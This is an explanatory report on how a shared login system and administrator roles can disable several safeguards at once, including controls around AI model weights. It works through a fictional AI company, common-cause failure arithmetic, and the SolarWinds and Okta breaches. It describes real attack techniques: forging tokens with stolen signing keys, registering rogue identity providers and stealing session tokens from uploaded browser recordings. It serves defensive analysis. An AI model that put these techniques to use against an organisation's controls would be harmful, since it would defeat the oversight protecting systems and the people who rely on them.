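# Shared identity and access management as a common-mode failure across safeguards

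## How logins and administrator roles tie safeguards together

Identity and access management is the set of systems and rules by which an organisation decides who may use its computers and what each person or program may do there. It includes login pages, passwords, accounts and each account's permissions. Many organisations manage all of this centrally, so an employee who logs in once can open the email, the payroll site, the source code and the cloud servers without typing another password.

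The same central system often governs the organisation's safeguards, which are the controls that prevent, detect or reverse misuse. Examples include limits on who can open a sensitive file, audit logs that record who did what, safety checks before release, and backups. Each safeguard has settings that somebody has permission to change. If one person can change them all, a single stolen password or bad appointment can undo every protection at once. When several safeguards fail together from one shared cause, it is called a common-mode failure. Engineers learned to count such failures in nuclear power stations well before cloud computing existed.

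The problem is acute for developers of AI systems. Somebody could copy a powerful model's files or reconfigure the service that runs it, and the controls around the model often run on the same commercial login and cloud services that banks and retailers use.

### One login, step by step

A modern login involves a user, the target system they want to reach, and an identity provider, a service that checks the user's identity and confirms it to other systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the target as relying on a verifiable statement from the identity provider, so the target never examines the password.

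Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft that responds to a run of attacks on cloud logins, set out the usual sequence in six steps. For an engineer at an AI company who wants to read an audit log, it goes like this:

1. The engineer opens the log viewer in a web browser and asks for access.
2. The log viewer has no passwords of its own to check, so it sends the browser to the company's identity provider.
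3. The identity provider looks up the rule for that particular system (a password may do for the canteen menu, while the audit log may also require a hardware key) and asks the engineer for proof.
4. The engineer supplies the proof. The identity provider issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the engineer and records the login, and signs it with a secret signing key.
5. The browser hands the token to the log viewer, which checks the signature and then looks up what this engineer may do.
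6. The log viewer opens, with those permissions and no others.

Step 5 depends entirely on the signature. The identity provider usually holds two linked keys. It keeps the signing key secret and gives out a verification key, which any system can use to confirm that the holder of the signing key issued a token and that nobody has altered it since. A well-made token also carries an expiry time and the name of the system that should accept it, so that a token issued for the canteen menu can't be used to open the audit log.

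Single sign-on lets an engineer use one login for dozens of systems. It is convenient and has security advantages. Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out that an organisation can set its login rules centrally and apply them evenly, whereas separate passwords for forty systems would mean forty sets of rules. When an employee leaves, the organisation has only one account to close. Forty badly run login systems may well be worse than one good one, so any argument for splitting up authority has to account for these advantages.

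A system that accepts tokens from an identity provider relies on that provider to check users. It cannot distinguish a token that the provider issued after a proper check from one that an intruder made with a stolen signing key, as the attackers did in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020. Some designs reduce this risk by keeping a live list of sessions at the identity provider, which each system can consult. Others put everything the system needs into the token, which scales better and works across organisations but makes a token hard to cancel before it expires. *Securing Core Cloud Identity Infrastructure*, a paper from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes these self-contained tokens as particularly vulnerable because the loss of a signing key can lead to widespread forgery.

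A token may carry a user's attributes as well as a name. According to NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, a target must trust the identity provider to report these attributes accurately, and targets often use them to decide what a user may do. Suppose the audit log is open to anyone whose token carries the attribute "member of the security team". Anyone who can edit the team's membership list at the identity provider can then decide who reads the log, without needing access to the log itself.

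### Who runs the accounts

Programs also log in, using accounts called application identities, which have their own credentials and permissions. The program that serves a model to customers needs one to read the model, and so does the nightly backup job. The six steps are much the same, except that a machine's stored credential replaces the engineer's hardware key.

Companies find these accounts easy to neglect. Singh, Kuzminykh and Ghita (2024), in *Industry Perception of Security Challenges with Identity Access Management Solutions*, interviewed 45 security professionals in late 2023, who named poor management of application identities among the leading problems with cloud login services. For on-premises login systems, the problems they named included a break-in to single sign-on that spreads to everything behind it. The interviews record what practitioners worry about but don't measure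 how often incidents occur. The number of such accounts is also growing. *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, an article in the telecoms trade publication Fierce Network, attributes a dramatic expansion to AI agents, each of which needs some way to log in.

A company that rents its computing keeps its accounts in a tenant, its own separate area inside a cloud service shared by many customers. Staff run the tenant through a cloud console, a website where they can create accounts, start and stop servers, and delete storage if their role allows it. An administrator role lets its holder change other people's permissions or the settings of safeguards, and somebody has to hold one from the first day. In Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, whoever signs up for the tenant automatically becomes its global administrator. That account is a root of authority, meaning a key,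 account, role or organisation that can grant or change every permission beneath it.

Companies that hope to contain this problem by separating the login service from the things it protects get only partial separation in Microsoft's products. Microsoft's customer documentation page *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains that the login directory and the customer's cloud resources (servers, storage and so on) have separate permission systems, and that a role in one grants no permissions in the other. The exception, also described there, is that a global administrator can assign themselves a further role that lets them see every cloud resource in the directory and grant access to any of them.

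The exception has good uses, such as recovering resources after the only person with access has lost it. The service logs each use, but in a separate directory log, not the standard one. If a company grants the global administrator role for only a few hours at a time, the extra access stays in place after the role expires, until somebody removes it.

Microsoft warns that global administrators "essentially have unrestricted access" and advises organisations to have fewer than five of them. It also tells customers to protect any system that can assign privileged roles as strictly as the roles themselves. A help-desk tool that can appoint administrators, for example, effectively carries the same power as an administrator account.

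### A fictional deployment with four safeguards

A hypothetical company runs one dangerous AI model in a single cloud tenant. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy, are kept in a storage area. Customers reach the model through a serving program. The company has put four safeguards against misuse around the model, each of a different kind and run day to day by different staff. One administrator role has authority over the whole tenant.

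| Safeguard | What it does in normal use | What the holder of the administrator role can change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to the weights | Only the serving program and three named engineers can read the file | Add any account to the list of readers |
| Audit log | Records each reading of the weights and each change of permissions, for the security team to review | Stop the recording, shorten the time for which records last, or shut the security team out |
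| Deployment gate, a check that a model must pass before it runs in service | Blocks a new version until it passes safety tests and two reviewers approve it | Replace the reviewers, or exempt a release from the check |
| Emergency stop | Lets the staff on duty shut the model down within minutes | Take that permission away from the staff on duty, or restart the service after they have used it |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires a flaw in any of the safeguards. For example, the storage area still admits the accounts on its list, but the holder of the administrator role has changed the list. A company could test all four safeguards every month, find no faults, and learn nothing about this weakness, because the tests would use the settings in place that day.

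The deployment gate uses two-party authorisation, meaning that a system blocks an action until two people approve it. However, the system can only check that the approvals come from two different accounts. An administrator who can appoint reviewers, or who can reset a reviewer's login and then use it, can therefore supply both approvals alone.

Control of the login system gives the same reach. Alpár, Hoepman and Siljee (2011), in *The Identity Crisis*, observed that in most systems of the time the identity provider held everything it needed to log in to other systems as any of its users. Its employees, or intruders who broke in, could therefore impersonate a user, and the target system could not tell the difference. At the fictional company, this makes even an audit log that nobody has switched off unreliable, because it would record that a particular engineer had read the weights when an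 impostor had logged in as that engineer.

A careful company would divide the administrator's work among lesser roles for storage, logs and releases. This limits what the holders of those roles can do, but it does much less to limit the root administrator above them. In Microsoft's case, a global administrator who starts with no access to cloud resources can grant it to themselves. The weights are then protected only by the chance that somebody notices. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that in many real cases of stolen or forged tokens, defenders could detect them only by watching account activity and combing through logs. The audit log may therefore be the most important of the four safeguards to keep out of the shared role's control.

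### Common-mode failure

The fictional company has built in redundancy, with several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Redundancy looks very powerful on paper because the small probabilities of each protection failing are multiplied together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides on the reliability of safety systems, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the systematic study of how redundancy fails to the US nuclear industry and its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. The literature mostly calls common-mode failure "common cause failure".

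Two failures A and B are independent if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If one failure makes the other more likely, the probability of both is higher than the product. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) defines a common-cause event as one in which two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. This excludes cascades, in which the failure of one component causes the next to fail. The manual does not present its definition as final, and other sources may define the term differently.

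Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed rather than one. At the fictional company, the root cause might be a stolen password, a bribe or a careless settings change, but the coupling factor is always the role with access to all four safeguards. Most spending on login security addresses root causes. Hardware keys make theft harder and training makes carelessness rarer, but neither changes that role's access.

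Rausand advises looking for coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same design, hardware, software, staff, procedures or location. The four safeguards are similar in who may change their settings, though they look diverse by most of these tests. A storage permission and an emergency stop, for example, share almost no code and fail in different ways. The permission records that show the similarity are in the identity provider and the cloud console, separate from the safeguards, so an engineer who inspected only the equipment could approve the design.

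The nuclear manual gives the example of a plant with three pumps that each need the same monthly maintenance. If staff service the pumps a month apart, and test each one a month after its service, they will probably discover a mistake on the first pump before anyone repeats it on the third. The manual allows the analyst to exclude that scenario. It also allows the analyst to exclude cases in which different people work on each pump, because a repeated mistake depends on how one person reads the procedure and how tired that person is. Neither reason for exclusion applies under a shared administrator role, because one person can alter all four safeguards in an afternoon, long before the next monthly test.

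### The arithmetic of a shared role

The following calculations use only illustrative inputs. They show how the quantities depend on one another and do not estimate the risk at any real company.

Take one determined attempt to misuse the fictional company's model. Suppose that each of the four safeguards fails to do its job in that attempt with probability 0.05, and that the failures are independent. All four then fail with probability

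0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625,

or one attempt in 160,000. Now add the administrator role. Suppose the attacker gains control of it in one attempt out of a hundred, and can then switch off everything. The probability that all four safeguards fail becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00000625 ≈ 0.010006,

which is some 1,600 times higher. The first term supplies almost the whole of it.

Adding safeguards barely reduces the chance of total failure if they all depend on the shared role. If failures were independent, a fifth safeguard of the same quality would cut that chance by a factor of twenty. If the fifth also depends on the shared role, the chance falls from 0.010006 to 0.010000, a reduction of less than a tenth of one per cent, and adding more such safeguards cannot bring it below 0.01. Halving the chance that the role is compromised halves the total, and redesigning the system so that the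 role cannot control one of the original four safeguards would reduce it to about 0.0005.

Roles usually have several holders, and an attacker can gain a role's permissions by compromising any one of them. If each of five administrators has an independent 0.01 probability of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049. The four safeguards together would then offer roughly as much protection as a single safeguard outside the role's control. This supports Microsoft's advice to appoint fewer than five global administrators, and any application identity with the same permissions should be counted too.

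The factor of 1,600 is the most striking number here but the least reliable, because it assumes that the four safeguards would be perfectly independent without the shared role. They would not be, since they run in the same cloud, the same few people probably configured them, and an attacker who defeats one learns something about the others. If the true probability without the shared role were 0.0001, the factor would drop to about 100. The floor of 0.01 is more reliable because it depends only on how often the role is compromised and how much its holder can access.

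Rausand recommends explicitly including a known shared cause, such as a common power supply or a shared piece of equipment, in the calculation, as the example above does with the administrator role. For the many small connections that analysts suspect but cannot list, they use a statistical allowance, most commonly the beta-factor model. This model assumes that a constant share b of each component's failures comes from a common cause, and that every component in the group fails when that cause occurs.

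For two safeguards, let Q be the total probability that each one fails. Of this, bQ comes from the common cause and (1 − b)Q from causes particular to that safeguard. Both fail if the common cause strikes or if each fails for its own reasons, so that, to a close approximation,

P = bQ + ((1 − b)Q)².

With Q = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.045 squared, or about 0.0020. P is therefore about 0.0070, compared with 0.0025 if the safeguards failed independently. The common cause accounts for about 70% of the occasions on which both safeguards fail, even though only 10% of failures have a common cause.

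A value of 0.1 for b is on the high side for industrial equipment. Rausand reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, estimates the figure with a checklist of about forty questions. The result is between 0.5 and 5 per cent for a safety system's logic units, and between 1 and 10 per cent for its sensors and the devices that carry out its commands. Some of the questions cover physical separation, and some cover whether different people maintain the different parts. At b = 0.01, P is about 0.0030, not far above its value under independence. The common-cause term becomes the larger of the two once b passes roughly 0.046.

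In the earlier example, each safeguard had a total failure probability of 0.0595, counting both its own faults and the loss of the shared role, which contributed 0.01. This gives a b of about 0.17, well above the standard's range for physical equipment, even though a 1% chance of losing the role may not have sounded alarming.

The better a company's individual safeguards are, the more a link between them raises P relative to what it would be if they were independent. If Q is halved to 0.025 and b stays at 0.1, P falls to about 0.0030. Independent safeguards would give 0.0006, so P is now nearly five times the independent figure, up from about three times before Q was halved.

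The model is crude because it assumes that a common-cause event disables every component. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, real events do not always do this, but the model's results are reasonable, if slightly pessimistic, for groups of up to three or four components. The assumption fits an administrator role better than it fits pumps, because the role's permissions cover every safeguard by design. Even so, an intruder who can disable all four safeguards may not do so. For example, someone who wants a copy of the weights has no need to disable the emergency stop.

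Rausand raises another difficulty with using the formula to judge a redesign. If an analyst lowers b and leaves Q alone, the formula counts the eliminated common failures as independent ones. Suppose the fictional company removes the common cause completely. With Q still at 0.05, P comes out at 0.0025. But the common failures no longer happen, so Q should drop to 0.045 and P to about 0.0020.

Nuclear plants have recorded pump and valve failures for decades, yet the manual shows that two reasonable assumptions about how plants carried out their tests lead to estimates of common-cause failure that differ by a factor of about two. A value of b for administrator roles at AI companies would be based on far less data. An attacker also looks for the coupling factor and targets it first, which is a reason to treat any figure from random equipment failure as too low for a deliberate attack.

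### From stolen credentials to insiders

Much of the public evidence about shared authority comes from break-ins by outsiders, but it also applies to insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access who may misuse it, including senior executives. In step 5 of the login sequence, the target system checks a signature and a list of permissions, so it cannot tell who is using the credentials or why. A thief who logs in with an administrator's credentials therefore gets the same access as the administrator. If the thief can then disable the logs and delete the backups, the administrator could have done the same before the theft.

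Alpár and colleagues note that users could be impersonated through an identity provider by employees of the company that hosts it or by hackers who break in. Under their technical definition of trust, one party trusts another if the second can break the first's security policy without the first's cooperation or knowledge. By that definition, the fictional company trusts everyone who holds the administrator role with the weights, regardless of the access rules in its staff handbook.

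The inference holds only for what the thief did with the role's own permissions. Intruders often combine methods, and some of what they achieve may depend on a software flaw that no employee would have had available. When they forge tokens with a stolen signing key, the comparable insiders are the people who could have used or copied that key, who may be far fewer than the company's administrators. Analysts therefore need to check which authority each step of an incident depended on.

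Where a thief with stolen administrator credentials succeeded, an insider with the same role would probably have found the job easier. Insiders know which logs the security team reads, and they can wait months for a convenient moment. Because they have a plausible reason to be in the system, they don't trigger the warnings that would expose a stranger, such as an alert about a login from an unfamiliar country. Hardware keys and stricter login checks stop many thieves but not insiders, who log in with their own valid credentials. This comparison concerns what insiders are able to do and leaves open how often they do it.

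However, an organisation knows who its insiders are. It interviewed them before hiring them, it can dismiss or sue them, and the police can find them, while a foreign intelligence officer working from abroad risks fairly little. Most administrators also have no wish to do harm. These facts may well make deliberate misuse by insiders much rarer than attempted theft, but we cannot tell how much rarer from a series of break-ins, however long. In the worked example, these facts would lower the insiders' share of the 0.01 and leave everything after it unchanged.

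This kind of deterrence requires a log that identifies the right person and someone with the authority to act on it. Anyone who holds the shared administrator role can stop the log or appear in it under a colleague's name. Seniority also weakens deterrence, because a chief executive who can appoint the administrators and dismiss the security team that reads the log has less to fear from the log or from anyone who would act on it.

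## SolarWinds, 2020: forged logins and a trusted software update

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells network management software. Its Orion product monitors a customer's servers and network equipment, and customers typically give it high privileges for this. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates and used it to enter government agencies and technology companies, where they mainly took emails and documents. The US government attributes the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*.

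Two common-mode failures made the campaign possible. Controlling the system that built SolarWinds' software let the attackers defeat the checks customers used to decide whether an update was safe. Inside some customers' networks, controlling the login server then let them defeat most of the checks on who was using the customers' cloud services.

### A genuine signature on a tampered update

Programmers write source code, and an automated build system turns it into the program that customers run. The company then signs the finished files with its signing key and puts them on its website. A customer's computer can check the signature before installing an update.

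SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers inserted their own code into Orion while the build system was assembling the product, leaving the stored source code unchanged. SolarWinds does not know exactly how or when they got in, but it found evidence that they had used stolen credentials and had access to its development systems and email for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the attackers inserted harmless code in this test to see whether it would reach the finished product. Their working backdoor went out in versions released between March and June 2020.

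A signature on software, like one on a token, shows only that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Checking the signature would have exposed a change made later, such as on the download site. But the malicious code was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it, so a customer who checked would have found the signature valid. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) identifies SolarWinds' signature, dated 24 March 2020, on the component that contained the backdoor.

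The other protections failed for the same reason. Programmers who reviewed the source code would have found nothing, because it was clean. Customers who downloaded only from the official site still got the tampered version, and those who followed the usual advice to install updates promptly got it sooner. In Rausand's terms, the build system was the coupling factor. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), Ramakrishna, who became SolarWinds' chief executive in January 2021, called the company's code-signing practices "inadequate" and promised independent parallel builds. SolarWinds has since set these up in three environments with separate credentials.

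Once installed, the malware also attacked the protections on the customer's machine. Mandia told the senators that it looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. According to FireEye's technical analysis, however, it disabled only some tools, and when it found certain others it stopped and tried again later. It disabled tools by changing the system's settings, which it could do because it ran with system-level privileges.

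SolarWinds counted up to 18,000 customers that downloaded an affected version of Orion, and it estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. The larger number overstates the exposure because some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the malware could not contact its operators. Senator Ron Wyden told the hearing that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had Orion on such a server. Orion did not need internet access to work, and the lack of access held as a barrier because it depended on the customer's network settings, which nobody could change from SolarWinds' build system.

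The company has an interest in reporting few victims, but other counts are of similar size. Microsoft had identified about 60 affected customers by February 2021, and CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* puts the total at nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. These totals also include organisations that the attackers entered in other ways, such as by trying passwords leaked from unrelated websites. CISA's acting director said that nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software, according to ProPublica. Among customers whose infected servers could reach the internet, the attackers' choice of targets was the main limit on the damage.

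### How the attackers forged logins

According to Mandia, the attackers at FireEye first sought keys and tokens so that they could enter the network the same way employees did.

Many organisations at the time ran their identity provider on their own premises. A common choice was Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft product that lets staff log in once and then use both office systems and cloud services. AD FS issues tokens in a standard format called SAML and signs them with a key kept on the customer's servers. Customers set up cloud services such as Microsoft 365, which includes email and document storage, to accept those tokens. An intruder with administrative control of the AD FS server can copy the signing key and use it on any computer to make valid tokens for any user.

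Reiner (2017) had described and named this technique three years earlier in *Golden SAML*, a blog post for the security company CyberArk. In the six-step login described in the previous section, the forger starts at step 5 with a finished token to hand over, and skips everything the identity provider would have done before that point.

Mandiant, the investigations firm that Mandia founded and FireEye later bought, called the attackers UNC2452. Its *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* lists the checks that Microsoft 365 makes when a token arrives. The table adds the login server's checks.

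| Check | Where it normally happens | Result with a forged token |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Login server | Skipped |
| Multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone | Login server | Skipped, and the forger can write into the token that it took place |
| Record that a token was issued | Login server | Never made |
| Signature | Cloud service | Passes, because the key is genuine |
| Expiry time, issuer and user's identifier | Cloud service | Pass, because the forger fills them in correctly |
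| Additional access rules, such as limits on location | Cloud service | Still apply, if the customer has set any |

In this arrangement, the cloud service relied on a statement in the token that the login server had carried out multi-factor authentication, rather than carrying it out itself. It would have accepted a forged token even if the company had issued a hardware key to every employee. Changing the impersonated user's password didn't stop the forger either, because the forger had never needed it.

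The login server had no record of the forged login because it had no part in it. It makes an entry when it issues a token, and the attackers had produced this one elsewhere. The cloud service did record the token's arrival, so the two sets of records disagreed. Weinert (2020), in *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs*, advised security teams to look for exactly this mismatch. ("Solorigate" was Microsoft's name for the attack, and Alex Weinert was its director of identity security.)

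Mandiant considered the comparison impractical for most organisations. Cloud logins could take up to 24 hours to appear in the records, one login might produce several entries in either set of records, and the clocks might be out of sync. AD FS also did not keep a full security record of successful and failed logins by default, so unless someone had changed that setting, a missing entry did not prove that a login was forged.

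Microsoft detected some forgeries because the attackers made mistakes. Weinert describes tokens valid for 40 hours instead of the standard one hour, and tokens that arrived before their stated time of issue. According to Mandiant, customers could not see these details in their own login records, so they depended on Microsoft to notice them.

Attackers seem to have used forged tokens in a minority of the break-ins. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that they had used Golden SAML in 15 per cent of the 60 cases the company had identified by then, or about nine organisations. ProPublica describes this as an attempt to downplay the technique. The figure may also be too low. Smith acknowledged other victims, and Weinert notes that Microsoft generally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days and never recorded complete tokens.

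An insider could have done the same thing. By default, the AD FS service account and the network's top-level administrators can access the secret that unlocks the AD FS signing key. According to Mandiant, administrative rights on the login server are also enough to extract the key. Mandiant recommends limiting access to these servers to a smaller group than the organisation's usual administrators.

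### Other routes to the same access

When the attackers did not steal a signing key, they could get the cloud service to accept one of their own. Weinert reports that in some cases they used an administrator's account to add a new trusted identity provider to the victim's tenant, which then accepted tokens signed with the attackers' key. They gave the provider a name that closely resembled a real server's, for example by replacing a zero with the letter O. One such addition could expose the whole organisation, because Microsoft 365 let a provider registered for one of a customer's internet domains authenticate users in all the others.

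Weinert suggests that the attackers may have chosen this route where a victim kept its signing key in a hardware security module, a device designed to prevent the key from being copied out. If so, the device worked as intended, and the attackers got around it by changing the list of trusted keys. A company that guards its signing key therefore needs to guard that list equally well.

The attackers also used application identities. After impersonating an administrator, they added their own credentials to software accounts that the victim already used. They favoured busy programs with wide permissions, such as those that archive email. Such a program can read every mailbox and logs in without a phone code, and its normal activity looks much like data theft. The attackers chose different programs at different victims, so investigators could not search for a single name. In some cases they created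 a new application identity, used it to give more permissions to an existing one, and then deleted it.

The attackers also used stolen passwords. Smith told the Senate hearing that they had typically obtained an IT administrator's password at the 60 customers Microsoft had identified. Some of the accounts they used had no multi-factor authentication, and some belonged to outside suppliers with standing access to the victims' systems.

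All of these routes led to control over the same permissions, so closing one did not remove the attackers. For example, credentials added to an email archive keep working after the victim replaces its signing key. Mandiant and Microsoft both told victims to replace the key twice, because Microsoft's cloud kept accepting the previous key for a time so that connected systems could switch to the new one.

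The incident response could also depend on the compromised login system. Microsoft advised victims to discuss the incident through separate accounts, such as accounts in a new tenant with no connection to the old one, because the attackers might be reading the company's email and could learn of planned countermeasures in advance.

### What happened to the audit logs

The attackers' administrator roles would have let them stop logging both on the login server and in the cloud tenant, but investigators documented less than that.

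FireEye reported that the attackers covered their tracks on individual machines. They replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it, and put the original back. They did the same with scheduled tasks, and they removed their backdoors once they had working credentials. A later Microsoft analysis, from January 2021, reported that the attackers turned off event logging on machines before working on them and turned it on again afterwards. Neither FireEye's account nor Weinert's reports that the attackers switched off the audit log for a victim's whole cloud tenant.

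They may have had little need to, because the cloud logs showed known users and familiar programs doing permitted things. FireEye found that the attackers mostly connected from internet addresses in the victim's country. Mandia said the only sign of compromise might be somebody logging in as an employee.

Routine expiry of audit records also removed evidence. CISA reports that standard Microsoft licences kept these records for 90 days. The tampered updates began in March 2020 and FireEye announced its discovery on 13 December, so customers on the standard setting had already lost any records from before mid-September. Customers could pay to keep records for a year, but buying this option later did not restore expired records.

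CISA notes that many tools for examining a Microsoft tenant needed global administrator rights, and it quotes a complaint from the security company CrowdStrike that this was excessive. A victim that brought in outside investigators might therefore have to give them control of the tenant, including the power to change evidence, to let them read its logs.

### How FireEye found the intrusion

FireEye was itself a victim, and the attackers had been in its network for "several months", as Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reported from the hearing. They worked in short sessions, up to a week apart.

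*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes how FireEye noticed the intrusion. In late November 2020, its security staff received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Employees often do this when popular new phones come out, so the alert would have been easy to dismiss. The staff followed up and established that the employee had not registered a new device.

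That answer was evidence the attackers could not alter, because it relied on the account owner's memory. They could use the account and attach a phone to it, so an automatic email asking the owner to confirm the change might well have reached them instead. The alert is harder to classify because it came from FireEye's own systems. Mandia did not say whether the attackers could have suppressed it, so the company may have been lucky that anyone saw it.

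More than 100 employees then worked on the investigation. When they ran out of other leads, FireEye's analysts took Orion apart, because the earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running it. They went through some 3,500 executable files and more than a million lines of low-level code, and found the backdoor. The attackers could delete their tools from a victim's machine, but they could not recall an update that thousands of customers had already downloaded. The genuine signature now helped the investigators by showing that the tampered file had come from SolarWinds and had not been planted on FireEye's server later. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

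Outside organisations also held useful evidence, which the attackers could not have deleted by taking over a victim's login system or administrator role. Microsoft could analyse requests to its cloud from many customers at once, which Weinert says is how it detected the suspicious tokens. FireEye also pointed to public surveys of the internet. The attackers had named their own servers after machines inside each victim's network to blend in, and anyone could find those names by searching the survey data.

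Few victims discovered the break-in themselves. Mandia told the House committees that victims had no idea until law enforcement or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, informed them. FireEye specialized in investigating intrusions and already had the right monitoring, so its success in detecting the break-in is weak evidence of how an ordinary company would have fared.

### The dispute over early warnings

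When Reiner published the Golden SAML technique in November 2017, he said an attacker needed powerful access to the victim's network before using it, so it was not a vulnerability in AD FS, SAML or any cloud service. He warned that a competent attack of this kind would be extremely hard to detect, and recommended controlling the AD FS account more closely and replacing the signing key regularly.

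Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, told ProPublica in 2024 that he had found the same weakness before CyberArk published it and had pressed Microsoft for years to act. He said the company's security response centre declined because an attacker would first have to break into a customer's own server. In the centre's view, that break-in crossed the "security boundary", and the later move into the cloud was only a consequence.

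Harris proposed that, as an interim measure, Microsoft tell customers to turn off the feature that carried on-premises logins over to the cloud. He says that a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that the change would disrupt the US government, whose employees could no longer use their smart cards to log in to cloud services. Harris recalls the manager adding that the measure could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a very large Pentagon contract, and calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

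Other people corroborated part of Harris's account. Three former colleagues, speaking anonymously, remembered him complaining at the time that the product group would not act. A New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned the department about the weakness, and it took his advice. The statements about the company's motives depend mostly on Harris's memory of private conversations, and by 2024 he was working for CrowdStrike, a competitor. The product manager did not respond to ProPublica's requests for comment.

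Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that its assessment of the issue had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus", and that it weighs disruption to customers, ease of attack and available defences when deciding what to fix first. Smith told Congress in 2021 that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. He also wrote that Microsoft's security staff learned of Golden SAML from the 2017 publication, like everyone else. That claim conflicts with Harris's account.

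There was some truth in the appeal to consensus. CyberArk's researchers told ProPublica that when they shared the idea with a group of specialists from several companies, the others were dismissive. But the consensus was about whether any single product was defective, and every product here worked as designed. AD FS signed tokens with its key, and the cloud service accepted tokens signed with that key. The danger came from the connection between them, because an attacker who took over one server on a customer's premises could also take over the customer's cloud accounts. A review centre that asks only whether an attacker has crossed a product's boundary is badly placed to catch this kind of problem. After the attack, Mandiant's white paper stated that there was no formal security boundary between a customer's own network and Microsoft 365.

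It is less clear how much harm Harris's measure would have prevented. By Smith's figures, it would have blocked the technique used in about nine of the 60 known cases, and the attackers had other routes into some of those organisations. It would also have made millions of people log in twice. After the attack, Microsoft decided the inconvenience was worth it. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Offers More 'Solorigate' Advice Using Microsoft 365 Defender Tools* (2021) quotes Weinert recommending that customers stop relying on their own login servers for Microsoft 365 "when possible" and let staff log in directly to Microsoft's cloud.

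A customer that follows that advice no longer keeps a signing key on its premises that an intruder could steal. Microsoft's cloud login service becomes the authority for its logins instead, and that service is open to other attacks. The security company Semperis (2024) announced a variant of Golden SAML that targets applications that trust a cloud-based identity provider such as Microsoft's Entra ID. Customers also depend on Microsoft's own signing keys, and attackers were using one of them by 2023.

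## Okta, 2022 and 2023: attacks on a login supplier and its customers' administrators

Companies that stop running their own login servers often rent the service from a supplier. Okta, an American company that specialises in this, provides single sign-on to more than 18,000 customers, each with its own tenant. A tenant's highest-level administrators, called super administrators, can appoint other administrators, reset colleagues' logins and relax the login rules.

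In autumn 2023 intruders took over login sessions at five of these customers, including administrators' sessions. They did this by breaking into Okta's customer support system, not its login service, and using information from files that customers had uploaded there.

### From a saved password to an administrator's session

The intruders first used an application identity in the support system, an account that could view and update customers' cases. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), David Bradbury, then Okta's chief security officer, traces the theft to an Okta employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop. The support-system account's username and password had been saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruders most likely got them by breaking into the employee's Google account or personal device, but has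 not established which.

A stolen password was enough to log in because programs cannot answer a request for a phone code. KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site, quotes the journalist Dan Goodin's view that Okta should have added other restrictions, such as limiting the network addresses from which the account could log in.

The intruders had access from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1 per cent of the total. Some of the files were HAR files, which record everything that a web browser and a website send each other. Okta's support staff ask for these recordings to reproduce faults. Bradbury warned customers in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that the recordings can also contain session tokens.

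After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session token, which the browser attaches to every later request so that the user does not have to log in again on each page. Anyone who copies the token and sends it from another computer looks like the same user continuing the session. The real user has already supplied the password and the hardware key, so neither stops the thief. The forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign had a similar effect, but the tokens stolen in the Okta attack were genuine, and Okta could cancel them once it knew which ones the intruders had.

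Three of the five customers published accounts of what happened: 1Password (a password manager), BeyondTrust (a seller of software for controlling privileged accounts) and Cloudflare (a large network that delivers and protects websites). According to BeyondTrust (2023), the intruders tried to use its administrator's session within 30 minutes of the upload. They were probably checking the support system for new files.

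### Why a separate support system was not separate enough

Okta stressed in its first announcement that the support system was separate from the production login service and that the intruders had not affected the login service. This was accurate as far as permissions went, since Okta reported no sign that the stolen account could open the login service or any customer's tenant.

However, the customers' files in the support system could give access to the login system. A session token in a browser recording gives its holder whatever access the user had when the recording was made. The people who ask a login supplier for technical help are often those who run the login system, and Okta later said that many users of its support system were administrators. Their recordings were far more dangerous than recordings from randomly selected employees would have been.

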